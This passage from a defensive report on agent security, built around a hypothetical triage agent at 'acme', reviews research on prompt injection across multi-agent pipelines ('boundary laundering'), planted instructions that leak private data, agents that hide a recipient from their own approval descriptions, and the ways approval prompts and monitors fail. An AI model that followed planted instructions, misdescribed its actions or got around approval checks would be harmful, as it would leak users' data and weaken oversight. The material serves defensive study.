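Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

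The first two agents followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted sentence and added the email to its plan. Each agent had kept the data it treated as untrusted out of its planning, but the stranger's text still controlled the outcome. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

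They also proved that the same problem arises in any system with at least two agents, a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents that can freely use one result in the next request. In any such system, some user request will let the untrusted data affect an agent's plan. Making each agent stricter doesn't help, because the mistake is in how the agents communicate.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data that depends on tool output has to be passed in the variables, which keep their source records and which the receiving agent's planner can't read.

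On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is probably an underestimate of the danger of boundary laundering, because the suite reuses AgentDojo's attacks, which predate this work. On the professional tasks, the new channel lowered completion by an average of only 3.2 points beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

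Acme would face the same problem if its public triage agent summarised each issue for a second agent in acme/payroll. The summary would look like a request from a colleague, although a stranger had written most of its content. GitHub's filter also loses provenance when it approves a bot's reply that repeats a stranger's words.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a reviewing agent doesn't know where a text came from. One agent retrieved and summarised a document, a second reviewed the summary without being told its source, and a third carried out approved actions. The document contained a false statement, planted by the researchers, that somebody had already approved the task.

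The reviewer never approved an unsafe task in this test, but it blocked about half of the legitimate ones because the false approval made them look suspicious. The false approval was conspicuous, so the result is weak evidence that a reviewer would resist a subtler one. It does show that an attacker can disrupt legitimate tasks without getting an unsafe one approved.

Safin and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a compromised program that approved everything. Every unsafe task went through when there were no further checks, but none did when the last agent also checked each action against an independent policy. Signed approvals alone made no difference if the attacker had the signing key, and the researchers note that a signature establishes where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted.

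An attacker's instruction can end up under a valid signature even if the attacker has no key. Suppose an acme maintainer copies a stranger's report into a signed task for the agent without noticing a hostile instruction in it. The signature proves that the maintainer sent the task and that nobody has changed it since. A program that checks only the signature would accept the stranger's instruction as the maintainer's own.

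Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested such checks on an agent that could delete files. A monitor outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no deletion succeeded outside the folders a token covered. But a deputy with a valid token caused deletions inside those folders in 31 of 42 trials.

Leong describes the perfect scores as a test that the program works correctly, not as an estimate of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. The October revision of the paper also withdrew or narrowed several claims from the August version. The 31 deletions are the more useful result for acme, because the monitor confirmed that the deputy had permission to delete those files but had no way to check whether anyone wanted them deleted.

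### Distorted answers and unexpected plans

Hostile text can also spoil an answer without changing any action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, but it is useless. An operator could require every part of the outgoing message to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise strangers' emails.

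At acme, this matters most if the quarantined model writes the public reply. A hostile issue could lead that model to write a false security warning, which the three rules would permit. In the run above, the planner writes the reply and takes only a function name from the issue. This is safer but makes the agent less helpful to someone with an unusual question.

Some reports also require steps that can't be planned before reading them. Suppose a stranger writes that the date bug appears only with a certain combination of settings and lists four steps to reproduce it. CaMeL's planner writes its program without seeing that list. FIDES's planner could inspect the issue and follow the steps, but the stranger's text would then lower the context's integrity, and the agent would again lose access to acme/payroll.

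Restricted answers help only if the maintainers can list them in advance. That is easy for choosing a label or finding the responsible team, but much harder for investigating a new bug.

Costa and colleagues counted how many AgentDojo tasks require the planner to learn something from the data before it can choose its next action. These made up 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but about 43% of tasks in both banking and Slack. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for issue triage. Value-level labels could preserve most of the agent's work if most of acme's reports only need sorting, but would preserve much less if many need investigation.

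### How close the tests come to a real repository

The test most like acme's situation used a simulated GitLab, a code-hosting site similar to GitHub. Kolluri and colleagues ran 48 cases with instructions planted on its pages. The attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of cases, depending on the model, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, because the planted text no longer confused the planner. With o1, task completion rose from 62.5% to 85.4%.

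But the agent's ordinary tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so it didn't have to understand anything a stranger had written. A triage agent has to get some information from a bug report to sort it. AgentDyn's GitHub tasks may be more realistic, but the published comparison of CaMeL and SARA combines their results with those from shopping and daily-life tasks, so it doesn't show how much either defence hinders repository work.

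The tests also focused more on whether strangers could control the agent's actions than on whether private data could escape. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Costa and colleagues enforced rules on private data, but in their tests they hid only untrusted values from the planner.

Peters-Gill and colleagues recreated an attack closer to the leak at acme, in which text in a public database leads an agent to read a private one. With CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are few, but the result is expected from CaMeL's design, because the planner had written its program before the hostile text arrived and the program didn't include the private read. Acme's task is harder because the maintainers want the agent to read the private repository.

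The researchers also assigned the labels themselves or took them from the test environment. In a live repository, the labels would have to come from years of issues, bot replies and text employees had pasted from elsewhere. If acme's records listed a pasted customer email as an employee's own writing, FIDES would show it to the planner as trusted text. CaMeL's planner still wouldn't see the email, but the interpreter's policy checks would treat it as coming from a trusted source.

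## When does human approval help?

Acme's agent can't publish the payroll team's workaround until a person permits it, however finely a monitor tracks labels. That person may also notice when a label is wrong. The protection approval gives depends on what the person can see and how many requests they have to review.

### Three places to ask

Acme could ask a maintainer to approve an issue before the agent reads it, a tool call before it runs, or a comment before it appears in public.

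| What the maintainer approves | What they can see | What they usually can't see | Step of the leak it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | Its full text and author | What the agent will do with it | The stranger's text enters the context |
| A tool call | The tool and its arguments, such as a file name in acme/payroll | Whose text led to the call | The agent reads the private file |
| The finished comment | The exact words and where they will appear | Where the words came from | The agent publishes the data |

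Requiring a maintainer to approve the issue, for example with a label, stops an attack only if the maintainer recognises the attack, and a request for payroll code can look like an offer of help. The agent's comment is easy to judge if it contains a salary, but harder if it contains six lines of code that could have come from either repository.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only calls without asking and requests approval for the rest. With this setup, the agent would open the salary file without the maintainer knowing, and the maintainer would be asked to approve only the comment.

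Many developers have similar priorities. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These priorities help protect files from damage, but the leak at acme begins with a read. However, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so many might refuse if the request made clear that the file contained salaries.

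### Why confirming every call fails

Systems that use human approval usually ask for it at each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that ask for approval while the agent works, most of them for every command or call. As DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* pointed out, these requests protect users only if they check the details carefully each time. If acme's agent handles 1,000 issues a month and makes four calls for each, the maintainers would have to check 4,000 requests a month, nearly all of them harmless.

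People respond to approval requests by clicking through them or turning them off. Invariant Labs noted in 2025 that many users choose "Always Allow". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* later reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026, and that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

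A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

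The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a maintainer with real salary records to protect. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after so many requests.

Developers describe the same habit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

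*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising in a different way. That can work when a developer is watching the screen, but nobody is watching when a stranger's issue starts acme's workflow at night.

Claude Code's classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it can't always determine where a value came from. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, which arises because it hides the results of tool calls from the classifier so that hostile text can't influence its decision. A provenance label could supply the missing information without exposing the classifier to the text.

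### Asking less often

With provenance rules, the monitor can allow calls that comply and request human approval only for those it would otherwise refuse. Suppose one in ten of acme's monthly reports requires payroll code, and each of these needs an endorsed issue and an approved comment. The maintainers would then get 200 requests instead of 4,000.

The measured reductions in approvals are smaller. On the AgentDojo tasks, Kolluri and colleagues found that basic labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their Prudentia agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every request in a successful task, so they measure how much work approval takes, not how good the decisions are.

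Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or publishing information. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach.

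Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. This is a reason for acme to make some decisions before the run. No triage job requires the salary records, so the monitor should refuse access to them and not ask a maintainer for approval.

### What an informed request looks like

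An approval request that shows only the next step can hide the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send summary totals, but not raw invoices, to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and both the file name and the recipient look fine.

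The researchers tested four versions of approval requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
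| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. This arrangement didn't help at all with violations that depended on several linked steps. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, so maintainers who rarely see an attack might do worse.

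For acme, suppose a maintainer has endorsed a report of the date bug, the agent has found the payroll team's workaround, and the secrecy rule would refuse the public reply. The monitor could then show this request:

| Part of the request | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Action | Post one comment on issue 412 in acme/widget |
| Reason for asking | The agent has read private code, and this comment would be public |
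| Outside text the agent has read | Issue 412, from an account with no earlier connection to acme; a maintainer endorsed this version at 10:14 |
| Private source | One file in acme/payroll, `dates/month_end.py` |
| Who could read the comment | Anyone on the internet; people following the issue may also get it by email |
| Payroll team's instructions | "Share the workaround. Do not share code or staff data." |
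| Exact text | "Thanks for the report. Until we release a fix, use 1 March and subtract one day." |
| Choices | Post this text once; refuse; inspect the full record |

The approval request lists the outside text the agent has read, because the monitor can't determine which text caused the comment. The list of private sources is useful even when the comment looks harmless. If that list included a file about another customer's contract, the maintainer should ask why the agent read it while working on a date bug.

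Acme should send this request to someone authorized to release payroll information. A volunteer who sorts issues in acme/widget can judge whether the reply is polite and accurate, but has no authority to publish the payroll team's work.

### Running exactly what the person approved

The agent shouldn't write its own approval request, because an agent misled by a stranger may describe its action misleadingly. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a trusted program outside the agent should build the request from the real action, display it where the agent can't alter or answer it, and let only the approved action run.

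*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested whether approvers decide differently when a separate program, rather than the agent, describes the action. In one case, the agent added a hidden recipient to an email and didn't mention it in its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the agent's description, and all 15 refused when a separate program listed the actual recipients. Overall, the approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the trusted ones. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The results show that the trusted descriptions contained the information needed to detect attacks, but the study included no human approvers, so it doesn't measure how often a tired maintainer would notice that information.

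An accurate description isn't enough if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues draw a comparison with European payment rules, under which a customer's approval code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. They looked for a similar link between approval and action in agent software, and found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight systems where they could measure this.

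*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties an approval to the circumstances in which the person gave it and lets the agent use it only once. At acme, the approval would cover the exact text of one comment on one issue. If the agent changed a word, it would have to ask again. The approval should also lapse if the audience changes, for example if a maintainer approves a comment in a private repository and the repository becomes public before the agent posts it.

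Some actions are much easier to display accurately than others. Weng built a prototype that explains shell commands, and it gave no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses. The missed abuses all used tools that the prototype trusted. A shorter list of trusted tools would catch more of them, but the prototype already marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect, so users would get even more requests. A comment is simpler because the maintainer can read all of it, which is another reason not to give a triage agent shell access.

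### GitHub's approvals for issue changes

In July, GitHub added a review step for some changes that agents make to issues. GitHub (2026) announced that agents would record a reason for each change and rate their confidence in it as high, medium or low. Changes below a chosen threshold wait on the issue until somebody accepts or declines them. An operator can also tell the agent to suggest changes instead of applying them.

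GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes four settings. The default, "Cautious", applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for approval, while "Full control" holds everything. The settings cover labels, fields, issue types, assignees and closing an issue, but not comments, so they wouldn't have held back the reply that leaked the file in GitLost.

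The confidence rating is also a poor guide to security, because the agent supplies it. An agent misled by a well-written issue may give the wrong change a high rating. The feature is better suited to catching ordinary mistakes, such as an uncertain choice between two labels.

GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". The server doesn't require the review, so an agent whose token allows it to change issues can apply a change directly. The review affects only changes that the agent submits as suggestions, while the token's permissions determine what the agent is authorized to do.

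Approval can still be part of authorization if acme's agent has no permission to post and a separate job posts only after a reviewer agrees. The agent then can't get around the reviewer by ignoring its instructions. Safe outputs make this arrangement possible.

### When nobody is there to ask

A triage workflow may need approval when nobody is available to give it. It can then wait, refuse, or continue with fewer permissions. Claude Code's auto mode combines some of these options. After a blocked action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it stops, according to Anthropic.

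If the agent waits for approval, it can still give the most useful answer, but the person who reported the bug may not hear anything until Monday. Waiting also lets a stranger fill the queue by opening many issues. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven systems they could measure limits such floods within a run. Their own design does limit requests, but flooding still succeeded against it 45% to 60% of the time in their simulations. Acme could merge duplicates and cap the number of requests waiting from each account, though an attacker with several accounts could still delay honest users. If nobody answers a request, it should expire and be treated as refused.

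Refusing the private read is simpler and safer, but it doesn't have to end the run. For most reports, acme would do better to let the agent continue without it. The agent could answer from the code in acme/widget and leave a request for the maintainers to consider in the morning. If they agree, a new run can search acme/payroll.

This works only if the agent hasn't read anything private. If it has, the secrecy rule blocks the public reply, and to answer that night the workflow would have to discard the context and start again with only the issue and the public repository.
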